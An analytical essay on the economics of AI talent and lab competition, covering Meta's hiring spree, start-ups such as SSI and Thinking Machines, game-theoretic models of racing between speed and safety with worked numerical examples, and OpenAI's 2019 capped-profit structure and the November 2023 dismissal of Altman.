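A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta does not change L, but she can still change the speed of progress. She may know which approaches failed at her old lab, which saves her new colleagues from trying them. She may also have more compute. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with α at 0.6, a researcher adds about four times as much at a lab with ten times the compute per person. But if both labs are rich in compute, her move mostly makes one better and the other worse.

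Even what she knows might have spread without her, because competitors learn a lot just from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

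Hires from universities or other industries do add to L, and there are many of them. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. That includes salespeople and lawyers, so the number of researchers may have grown more slowly. Each new researcher also adds less to progress than her work at the lab suggests, because she has stopped doing her previous work. If she was already publishing research that the labs used, part of her contribution at the lab only replaces that research.

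The money that buys compute probably matters most. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. That makes α equal to 0.5, so doubling the compute in the example above would cut five years to about 3.5. The 0.5 is only an assumption, but even a modest exponent produces a lot of progress when the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, as it was doing according to an estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite. They add that investors' expectations, rather than current revenue, finance most of the labs' budgets. Someone who buys AI shares in the hope of escaping the permanent underclass may therefore do more to speed up AI than someone who gets a job in the field, at least if the investor is rich.

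More money for compute doesn't necessarily mean more compute for safety. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab divides its compute between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. At any given time, using more compute for capability leaves less for customers or safety.

### When extra money mostly raises pay

Money can also go into salaries without producing much more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that when the US government spends more on research and development, a significant part of the new money goes to higher wages for people who would have been doing research anyway. This happens because most of the spending is pay, and the supply of scientists and engineers responds only weakly when pay goes up. Goolsbee used wage survey data to show that federal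 spending had raised scientists' pay, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work has close ties to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of how effective research policy is may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

Higher wages also raise costs for other employers. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes an example from Goolsbee in which the government bids up the wages of electrical engineers. Computer manufacturers with no federal funding have to pay their own engineers more, and some do less research as a result.

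Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and pays each $1 million. Investors raise its pay budget from $100 million to $130 million, but it can find only five more people who are good enough. If the lab splits the budget equally, each researcher gets about $1.24 million. The budget has grown by 30 per cent, but the staff has grown by 5 per cent and, with β at 0.4, research is 2 per cent faster.

Goolsbee's argument is probably strongest for star AI researchers and weakest for junior engineers. Pay for the top 1 per cent of industry researchers had more than tripled even before ChatGPT, which fits an acute shortage of a few people. Labs can't quickly produce more people with five years' experience of training frontier models. But they couldn't have doubled their staff each year if the supply of all their workers were fixed, and high pay today will send more students into the field.

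If a company pays its staff in cash, a bidding war for researchers leaves it with less to spend on chips. Paying in equity largely avoids this, because the existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company. An AI lab with a fast-rising valuation can therefore bid for researchers and build data centres at the same time.

### Whether someone else will take the job

People who worry about AI but take a job at a lab anyway can argue that somebody else would do the work if they refused. This is often partly true, and how true it is depends on the same shortage.

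When a qualified person turns a job down, labs have to raise pay slightly to fill their vacancies. The higher pay attracts some people who wouldn't otherwise have come and leads labs to hire slightly fewer researchers. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in pay makes labs want 1 per cent fewer researchers. If it also brings in 4 per cent more qualified people, others fill four-fifths of the gap and the field shrinks by 0.2 of a person. If it brings in 0.25 per cent more, others fill one-fifth and the field shrinks by 0.8 of a person. In the five-year example, the refusal delays AGI by about 21 minutes in the first case and 84 minutes in the second.

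It is hard to believe both that AI talent is scarce enough to be worth nine-figure pay and that a talented person's refusal makes no difference. A lab can replace her if her skills are common, but if they are rare, it loses most of what she would have contributed. The replacement argument is therefore weakest for the people labs most want to hire. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* raises the possibility that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers couldn't replace one genius.

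It also assumes that the replacement would otherwise have been doing nothing relevant. If she comes from another frontier lab, that lab now has a vacancy, and the same question applies to whoever fills it. The argument also doesn't work for large groups. One engineer may be easy to replace when 200 other people want the job, but not if all 200 refuse it too.

The replacement argument also applies to good work. A safety researcher who joins a lab can claim credit only for what she does better than the person who would have got the job. She might still be right to join, because the person hired instead might care less about safety.

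### The cost to public science

When a researcher leaves a university for a lab, the university is harmed and neither the researcher nor the lab compensates it. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, argue that universities pursue curiosity-driven research that isn't profitable and criticise technology from the outside, which companies mostly don't do. They cite a 2025 analysis of nearly seven million papers, in which the most cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two extremes, so it doesn't mean that most young stars leave, but it suggests that universities are losing the people who would have trained the next generation.

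This externality falls on students and the public, but it doesn't necessarily make AI develop faster. Labs still read the academic literature, so having fewer academics could slow them down a little. Findings made at a lab may also stay secret for longer.

Researchers also care about things other than money. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which researchers accept about 20 per cent less pay for industry jobs that allow them to publish than for similar jobs that forbid it. They advise universities to spread pay more evenly and to compete on freedom and purpose. A preference worth 20 per cent of pay won't keep many people from leaving for jobs that pay several times as much, but it might keep some.

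They also doubt that the labs are spending wisely. They argue that tech companies believe in the legend of the "10x engineer", who supposedly has ten times the impact of a colleague, while the evidence from science favours large teams and strong institutions. For over a century, papers by larger teams have had more impact. This is weak evidence about the value of star researchers, since important projects may attract both big teams and brilliant people. But if Sanders and Schneier are right, a company that spends a fortune on famous researchers should gain little from it.

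### Meta's campaign

In 2025 Meta ran something close to this experiment. It released its Llama 4 models in April, and according to Epoch AI, there were later reports of discussions about abandoning the largest, Behemoth, in favour of a closed model. Meta set up a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, and began hiring the best researchers it could find.

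Meta first tried to buy whole companies. The business site Verdict reports that Meta failed to acquire Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and in June 2025 hired its co-founder Daniel Gross. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, rejected a bid from Meta, and by October its co-founder Andrew Tulloch had returned to Meta. Verdict treats the link between the bid and his move as a rumour.

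Meta's offers are less certain than its hires. Axios reported first-year packages of more than $100 million, and Sanders and Schneier mention a reported offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher, who had co-founded a start-up that trains AI agents to use computers. Large packages usually depend on staying for years, so an offer may not be paid in full. There is no public list of what Meta's recruits received.

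The two start-ups refused to sell, although Verdict observes that companies like these struggle to match what Meta can pay. OpenAI also hired from Thinking Machines, taking two more senior people, Luke Metz and Barret Zoph, in January 2026. Metz joined Meta that August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026), so he had worked for three rival labs in under a year. These hires moved existing researchers between labs rather than adding new ones.

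Some of Meta's people left. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, left after 12 years to found a company that builds "world models", which simulate the physical world. He reportedly couldn't pursue them properly at Meta. Tulloch stayed less than a year after returning. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported in September that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched its new Muse models.

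A safety team had the shortest stay. In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests AI systems for weaknesses and had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had left by October. A Meta spokesman said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* reports that he blamed differences in working approach and said the company was still committed to safety. There is no public sign that the team had tried to delay a model, but Meta still lost a group of safety specialists after four months, having spent heavily on making its AI more capable.

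### What Meta got for its money

The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, a year after Llama 4 and about ten months after the hiring began. Meta announced version 1.1 on 9 July in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, which claims major gains in coding and in using computers and other tools. Version 1.3 followed in September.

Meta released its newest model, Muse Ember, on 9 November. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) compares it with other companies' models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Meta says Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost, and that no model on the index scores higher for less money per task. These claims rely on Meta's own estimates of Ember's cost. If they are right, Meta now leads in one part of the market. But Haiku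 is also a small, cheap model, so the comparison doesn't show how far Meta's best model is from the best of Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Even if that gap closed completely, it would be poor evidence that Meta had sped up AI as a whole. If Llama 4 scored 20 on a hypothetical index when the leader scored 40, and Muse Spark scored 55 when the leader scored 60, Meta would have cut the gap from 20 points to 5. The leader would also have improved by 20 points, and Meta's hiring might have had nothing to do with that improvement.

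The frontier kept advancing, but not obviously faster after Meta started hiring. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, another combined score, Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8 at 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis has the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose by 17 points between OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is only slightly faster. A small effect from Meta could easily go undetected in these figures.

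The production function suggests a small effect. Suppose Meta hired 50 star researchers, each worth ten ordinary ones. If all of them were new to the field, that would be like adding 500 people to the 10,000 in the example, which would bring AGI forward by about five weeks. Most of the publicly named recruits already worked in AI, many at rival labs, so the true figure would be much smaller.

A rival explanation for Meta's recovery is its spending on chips rather than its hiring. Meta's capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025, and it planned up to $145 billion for 2026. Fifty people on packages like the reported $250 million would cost about $3.1 billion a year, or 4 per cent of Meta's 2025 capital spending. Epoch AI thinks compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. In a footnote about compute-rich labs poaching talent, it leaves open how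 Meta's hiring spree will turn out.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation perfectly, because data centres that Meta pays for in late 2026 can't have trained a model it released in April. Much of the spending also goes on running Meta's existing products. Meta already had plenty of compute when it made Llama 4, so chips alone evidently weren't enough. The most likely explanation is that Meta already had the computers and the new staff knew better how to use them. They may have brought methods from OpenAI and elsewhere that Meta would otherwise have taken longer to work out. Meta's history alone can't settle this, because the company changed its staff, leadership and budget all at once.

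If so, hiring mainly changed Meta's rank among AI companies. That fits a prisoner's dilemma among the employers. If Meta and OpenAI both double their offers to the same 100 people, each may end up with about as many as before at twice the price. They can't simply agree to stop, since US competition law generally forbids companies from promising not to hire one another's staff. The researchers are paid very well as a result and have no reason to want the bidding to end.

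## New labs founded by researchers who leave, and a model of more competitors

A researcher whom several large labs want to hire can also start her own lab, and investors will fund it long before it has anything to sell.

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, some months after he joined a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, whom VentureBeat describes as Apple's former AI lead. That September SSI raised $1 billion. It had 10 employees at the time, according to CTech, so the investment came to $100 million per employee. People close to the deal put the company's valuation at $5 billion. By February 2025 SSI was seeking more than $1 billion at a valuation of over $30 billion, though it had no revenue, Fortune (2025) noted. It eventually raised $2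 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, still without a product, The Decoder reported. The venture capital firm Greenoaks provided $500 million of this, according to OODA Loop.

SSI's first investors had made about six times their money on paper in well under a year. The second group got about 6 per cent of the company for its $2 billion. If those were SSI's only two rounds, the remaining shares, for founders, staff and future hires, were worth roughly $25 billion on paper.

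Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 after leaving OpenAI. That July, before it had a product, the company raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. In October it released Tinker, a service for customising open AI models.

Both labs turned down Meta's offers to buy them but soon lost founders to larger companies. Gross and Andrew Tulloch went to Meta, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz went to OpenAI.

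The founders mostly gave reasons other than money. SSI promised at launch that it would have a single product, safe superintelligence, and a business model that would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. Murati said she was leaving OpenAI to make time and space for her own exploration, and her new lab promised to publish much of its research. Yann LeCun also reportedly left Meta for research freedom.

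These reasons may well be sincere, but they are hard to test. A founder would accept $2 billion from investors who don't ask for a product whether she wanted freedom from commercial pressure or wanted to become a billionaire. Refusing to sell to Meta doesn't reveal her motive either, since she might refuse because she expects her shares to rise sixfold again. The investors will also want their money back eventually, regardless of what the launch announcement promised.

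There are now more labs, whatever their founders wanted. Several recent models of the race to AGI suggest that new competitors might be bad for the public, although economists usually see them as good for it.

### The choice between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first and win a valuable prize, but has less left to reduce the chance that it causes a disaster if it wins. The disaster harms every firm, including those that were careful.

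Their main result is that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the industry spend more of it on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. The following example shows how this can happen, using simple formulas and numbers that are not Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' own.

Suppose a few identical labs share a fixed pool of chips and researchers. If they used all of it for speed, AGI would arrive after two years on average, and if they used half, after four. The chance that AGI causes a disaster equals the fraction of its resources that the winning lab was using for speed, so 30 per cent means a 30 per cent chance. The winner gets $100 billion if there is no disaster. A disaster costs each lab $100 billion, which is what 10,000 staff would lose if each valued her own survival at $10 million. The labs discount the future at 5 per cent a year.

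Call the share spent on speed s, the prize V, the loss L and the number of labs N. When AGI arrives, its expected value to each lab is

(1 − s) × V/N − s × L

The first part is the lab's one-in-N chance of winning a prize, which it gets only if there is no disaster. The second part is the lab's loss, L, if there is a disaster, no matter who causes it.

Each lab picks the share that is best for itself, given what the others do. None of them wants to change its share when

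V − 2s(V + L) = [Rs / (Rs + d)] × [(1 − s)V/N − sL]

Here R is 0.5 a year, the rate at which AGI would arrive if the labs spent everything on speed, and d is the discount rate. The left side is what a lab gains from slightly more speed, after subtracting the extra danger if it wins. The right side is what it can expect from letting the race go on as before. Solving for s gives:

| Labs sharing the pool | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Average time until AGI | Expected value of AGI to each lab |
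|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 13.8 years | +$71 billion |
| 2 | 22.1% | 9.0 years | +$17 billion |
| 3 | 25.0% | 8.0 years | 0 |
| 4 | 26.5% | 7.6 years | −$8 billion |
| 5 | 27.3% | 7.3 years | −$13 billion |

A lab with no rivals hurries only a little. It would rather have the $100 billion prize sooner, but nobody else can take it. When a lab with rivals speeds up, it also takes some of their chance of winning. With two labs, half of its extra chance comes at the other's expense, and with five labs, four-fifths comes at the expense of the other four. Taking that chance from rivals benefits the lab but not the industry as a whole.

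In this example the second lab does most of the damage, and the fifth adds less than one percentage point to the risk.

### When labs race at a loss

With four or more labs in the table, each lab expects to lose money from AGI but races for it anyway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same in their model. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, AGI's expected value for the firms changes from positive to negative, but they still race.

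Dziuda explained the reason to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches. If other firms cause a disaster, a firm suffers from it whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the example with four labs, a lab that races expects to lose $8 billion when AGI arrives. If it stops working on speed while the other three carry on, it can't win the prize but still has a 26.5 per cent chance of losing $100 billion, so it expects to lose $26 billion. Its withdrawal delays AGI somewhat, but even counting that delay, dropping out costs about three times as much as racing.

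So the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. All four would prefer that nobody raced, and they would do better still if they all raced slowly. If all four spent only 7 per cent on speed, AGI would take about 29 years on average and each lab would expect to gain about $7 billion in today's money instead of losing about $6 billion.

In the example, the critical number of labs is 2 + V/L. If the prize were worth four times the loss, up to six labs could race without expecting to lose. If the loss were ten times the prize, even a race between three labs would leave each of them worse off than if it had never begun, although fear would lead them to spend more on safety and so reduce the chance of disaster to about 5 per cent. A lab's leaders can therefore be sincerely afraid of AGI and still build it as fast as they dare. Dziuda and her colleagues offer this as an explanation for executives who warn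 about AI while investing billions in it. But an executive who thought the risk was small and wanted favourable regulation might say and do the same things.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion and uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms race at a loss. It assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If customers can easily switch to a second or third lab, the prize for being first is smaller and the pressure to race is weaker.

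The model leaves out the losses of people outside the labs. In the example, a lab weighs $100 billion of its own against the prize and ignores eight billion other lives. Even the slow race that suits all four labs could be far too fast for everyone else, and this externality is much larger than the harm the labs do to one another.

### Why more money can cut the risk or raise it

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also ask what happens if the number of firms stays the same and each gets more resources. In their model, AGI always arrives sooner, and the risk of disaster falls if there are fewer firms than the critical number and rises if there are more.

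The example shows the same pattern. Doubling the resources of two labs cuts the average time until AGI from 9.0 to 4.7 years and the chance of disaster from 22.1 to 21.4 per cent. With two labs, AGI is worth having, so labs neglect safety partly because they are impatient to get it. They gain less by hurrying when AGI is coming soon anyway.

In the model, doubling the resources of four labs cuts the time to AGI from 7.6 to 3.7 years but slightly raises the chance of disaster, from 26.5 to 26.8 per cent. Each lab expects AGI to make it worse off, so it would like to delay AGI and goes a little slower. With more resources, AGI will come soon whatever a single lab does, so each lab gains less from delay and cares more about winning.

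Here the risk changes by less than one percentage point, while the time until AGI roughly halves. If outsiders can use extra years to prepare for AGI, they may care more about the lost time than about the change in risk, even when risk falls.

### Two models that disagree about numbers

The effect of an additional lab varies a great deal between models of the AI race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, gives each lab its own compute, so a new lab doesn't take anything from the existing ones. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that slows down is better prepared when it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the dangers of the AI models it already has.

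Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. He measures the danger as a cumulative hazard, which for small risks is nearly the same as the probability of catastrophe. Three labs acting together would accept a month of delay if it lowered the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. When they race, each requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, which accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, and the fear of losing the prize accounts for 7.5 points.

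In his model, two racing labs use 11 per cent of their compute to make AI models more capable, three use 50 per cent and four use 95 per cent, the most the model allows. As the number of labs rises from two to three to four, the time between AI that automates programming and AI that beats top human experts falls from 28 months to 18 and then 15, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent to 75 and then 81.

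Gan's figures for three labs are assumptions, not findings. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose how strongly the prize depends on speed so that three labs would use half of their compute. The jumps on either side of three follow from that choice and his other assumptions. He also assumes that if labs use the same share of compute, the total danger is the same regardless of how many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

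Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors a year before he co-wrote the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In his earlier model, a single developer is the safest, two are the most reckless, and each additional developer beyond two reduces recklessness, at least if developers value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe.

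The difference has two causes. In Polborn's earlier model, safety has no direct cost, and a developer only decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Only the least restricted system can trigger the catastrophe, so five equally careful developers are no more dangerous than two. With more competitors, a developer gains less by loosening its restrictions, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. The gain is roughly proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, which gives 0.25 for two developers, 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten.

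His result depends on the new developers being no more reckless than the old ones. In the same model, everyone ends up as reckless as the developer who most wants to win, because a developer who holds back while another takes the risk just loses. A new lab whose founder badly wants to win can therefore make every lab less safe, but very cautious founders who start a lab to set a good example make no difference.

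It is hard to say which model is closest to reality. Safety research uses researchers and chips that a lab could use to make its AI more capable, which is evidence for the models that assume scarce resources. But real labs differ in size, ability and caution, and all three papers get their results about the number of labs mainly by adding labs that resemble the existing ones.

### New money, or the same people split up

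SSI and Thinking Machines drew staff from OpenAI but raised money from investors, so they fit neither a model in which labs share a fixed pool of resources nor one in which each new lab brings its own. Whether new labs divide existing resources or add to them makes a large difference to how soon AGI comes.

Suppose three labs share the pool in the example and a fourth appears. If the four divide the same pool equally, AGI arrives after 7.6 years instead of 8.0. If the fourth lab brings new resources equal to those of each existing lab, AGI arrives after 5.6 years. The chance of disaster is between 26 and 27 per cent in both cases.

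Splitting up could also waste resources. Four labs run more duplicate experiments than three, and a team that worked well together may work badly in two halves. If the split wastes 10 per cent of the pool, AGI takes 8.4 years, so the new lab slows AI down. But the chance of disaster still rises from 25 to 26.4 per cent, because the labs compete harder for the prize. If new labs weaken OpenAI and give more time for safety, this harder competition could therefore remove much of the benefit of the delay.

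The departures of Gross, Tulloch, Zoph and Metz reversed some of the splitting. In the example, going back from four labs to three would undo the harm. But the two start-ups stayed open after these founders left, and they kept the money they had raised, which they could use to hire replacements. The larger labs, meanwhile, regained researchers. The result may be more total resources and just as many competitors, which is especially bad for anyone who wants more time.

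Some of the money invested in the start-ups would probably have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic otherwise, so that part didn't add to the total invested in AI labs. It is impossible to know how large that part was, but investors who want to own part of a lab run by Sutskever can't do so by buying shares in OpenAI.

### Labs that are far behind

These models are hard to apply to SSI and Thinking Machines, mainly because neither lab is the equal of OpenAI or Anthropic. SSI raised $3 billion in its two rounds, about 15 days of Meta's capital spending in 2025.

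Suppose a fourth lab enters the example with resources equal to 1 per cent of the existing pool. It reaches AGI first about once in 85 races. The three leaders raise the share of their spending that goes to speed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The newcomer is the least careful of the four, putting 29 per cent of its spending into speed. It has little to lose by taking risks, because it will probably have to live with whatever a bigger lab builds.

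Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, and players tended to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had just made one.

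The evidence about falling behind is weak, though. The researchers had planned to test two other ideas, that higher risk makes people more careful and that their general attitude to risk predicts their choices, and found support for neither. They looked at race position only afterwards. In their full statistical models, the effect of being ahead was barely significant when they controlled for each player's first choice and not significant otherwise. The risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone. The finding that players copy an opponent's unsafe choice is stronger, and more worrying for an industry in which the labs watch one another closely.

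A small lab could still matter a lot if it has a better idea, a possibility the example leaves out. SSI's investors were presumably betting on this, because they couldn't have expected it to outspend Google. If progress towards AGI depends mostly on compute, SSI's chance of winning is about as small as its budget would imply, but it is much better if one insight could replace a great many chips. The leaders would then have reason to worry about it. Similarly, LeCun's company was never really in the race if world models fail, but if they succeed, it will have found a new route to dangerous systems that the existing labs can copy.

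A new lab's staff and ideas can also end up in a larger lab. When Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI, they presumably brought back whatever they had learned at Thinking Machines, which its investors had paid for.

The founders have done well so far. They gained valuable shares or a way back to a large employer, and often both, and they show little sign of regretting the competition. If new labs add to the danger, outsiders bear most of the harm.

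### What governments and labs could do

Consolidation is the remedy that follows most directly from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. In their example, merging four labs into two lowers the chance of disaster from 26.5 to 22.1 per cent and delays AGI by a year and a half. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda favours combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. This is nearly the opposite of normal competition policy, and it would give enormous power to one or two companies, a drawback the models don't include. Polborn's earlier model also gives a reason not to stop at two labs.

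Limits on resources, such as caps on computing power, would delay AGI in every case. But with few labs, a cap could make each lab skimp on safety, for the same reason that extra resources made two labs in the example slightly safer. A government would need to know whether the number of labs was above or below the critical number. In the example, that depends on how much labs value winning compared with how much they fear disaster, and no regulator can measure either with any confidence.

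A lab could also promise to go slower. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all may end up better off. This could work because losing to a less dangerous rival is less frightening, so competitors have less reason to race against it.

Gan is less hopeful. In his model, a small act of restraint by one lab makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab is worth without it, where N is the number of labs. With two labs this always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that amount, and with four, more than eight times. So each new lab makes it less likely that the others will slow down in response. A rule that binds every lab works much better. If a common rule delayed all three labs in his model by no more than a year, the probability of catastrophe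 would fall from 75 to 47 per cent.

In Gan's model, requiring safety work without limiting speed reduces risk less than one might hope, because labs respond to the greater safety by advancing faster. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, the labs would raise the share they use to advance from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. Gan applies the same reasoning to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which has auditors check safety but lets each lab go as fast as it likes.

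Promises may be easier to keep if labs can watch and respond to one another over many years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can match a careful pace or race. They are more likely to be able to sustain the careful pace when the risk is higher, when they are more patient or when safety research moves faster. If the risk is low enough and they discount the future heavily enough, they always race. This suggests that agreements will be hardest to reach early, when the danger still looks small and new labs are easiest to found.

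Other remedies make winning less attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends making companies legally liable for unsafe AGI and sharing the prize among them. Publishing research can have a similar effect. Gan finds that in an ideal version of open source, where every lab publishes each discovery immediately, nobody can get ahead and the labs slow to the pace they would choose together. A lab that publishes while its rivals keep secrets, as Thinking Machines might if it kept its promise, mostly gives free ideas to those rivals and to foreign competitors without bringing about this slowdown.

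Finally, a government could enter the race itself. UChicago Harris describes a public project that puts safety before speed, which might reach AGI more safely and encourage private labs to be more careful. In the example, a public lab joins three private labs, has the same resources as each of them, and spends only 10 per cent of those resources on speed. The overall chance of disaster falls from 25 to 23.5 per cent because the careful lab sometimes wins. But AGI arrives about a year sooner, and the private labs spend slightly more on speed because they have one more competitor. The public lab would do more good if it replaced a private one or hired researchers who would otherwise work for the private labs, though the pay at those labs would make them hard to hire.

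## OpenAI: staff shares, investor terms and the limits on profit and control

OpenAI's founders expected financial incentives to conflict with the company's purpose, so in 2019 they wrote limits on profit and on shareholders' power into its legal structure. In November 2023 the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares, forced the board that enforced those limits to reinstate the chief executive it had just dismissed. Two years later OpenAI dropped the limit on profit, as its investors had demanded.

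### The 2019 design

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (OPB, 2026) reports that its founders, including Elon Musk, who donated $38 million, later decided they needed a for-profit company to attract top talent and raise large sums. Musk wanted control of this company, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. A year later the others set up the company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. It knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money and still serve its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

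The nonprofit's board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive or refuse to sell a technology, even if doing so lost shareholders money. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its Charter, a statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The agreement was meant to stop shareholders from insisting on profit when, for example, the board wanted to hold back a dangerous model.

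Other rules restrained the directors. Only a minority could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did couldn't vote on payouts to investors and staff or on other decisions where profit and mission might conflict.

The cap on returns limited how much of the wealth from AGI could go to shareholders. OpenAI's first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would reach the cap after returning $1 billion. Fortune (2019) reported that staff equity was also capped and that later investors had different caps.

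A cap can also change which risks investors want a company to take. Suppose one plan has a 1 per cent chance of returning 1,000 times the investment, a second has a 20 per cent chance of returning 50 times, and both otherwise return nothing. Without a cap, each plan returns 10 times the investment on average. If returns are capped at 100 times the investment, the first plan's average return falls to the amount invested, while the second's is unchanged, so investors prefer the second.

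The cap doesn't weaken investors' desire for profit while their returns are far below it. An investor who has tripled her money, and may still make 100 times her investment, wants more profit as much as any other investor does. So the cap mattered mainly for who would own the wealth if OpenAI succeeded on a historic scale, and did little to slow the company down before then. Under a later rule change, the cap was due to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would have doubled it in about four years.

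### Five days in November 2023

On Thursday 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman, the chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors: Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Field's account draws on evidence from a lawsuit Musk later brought against OpenAI.

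According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Altman joined a board meeting at noon on Friday, California time, and the directors sacked him with immediate effect. Publicly, they said only that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned that evening.

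On Saturday Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that a tender offer for staff shares was now in doubt. The offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and had been likely to close as early as December. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) spread the news further on Sunday, so employees could by then read that the dismissal might cost them money.

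In a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. This is from Sutskever's sworn evidence of October 2025, part of which appears in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He also described a call that weekend about merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. Sutskever was against merging with Anthropic, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

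On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision. Murati had by then sided with Altman, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. By Monday evening, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Field puts the eventual number above 750. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman. The staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, although the assurances were reportedly only verbal.

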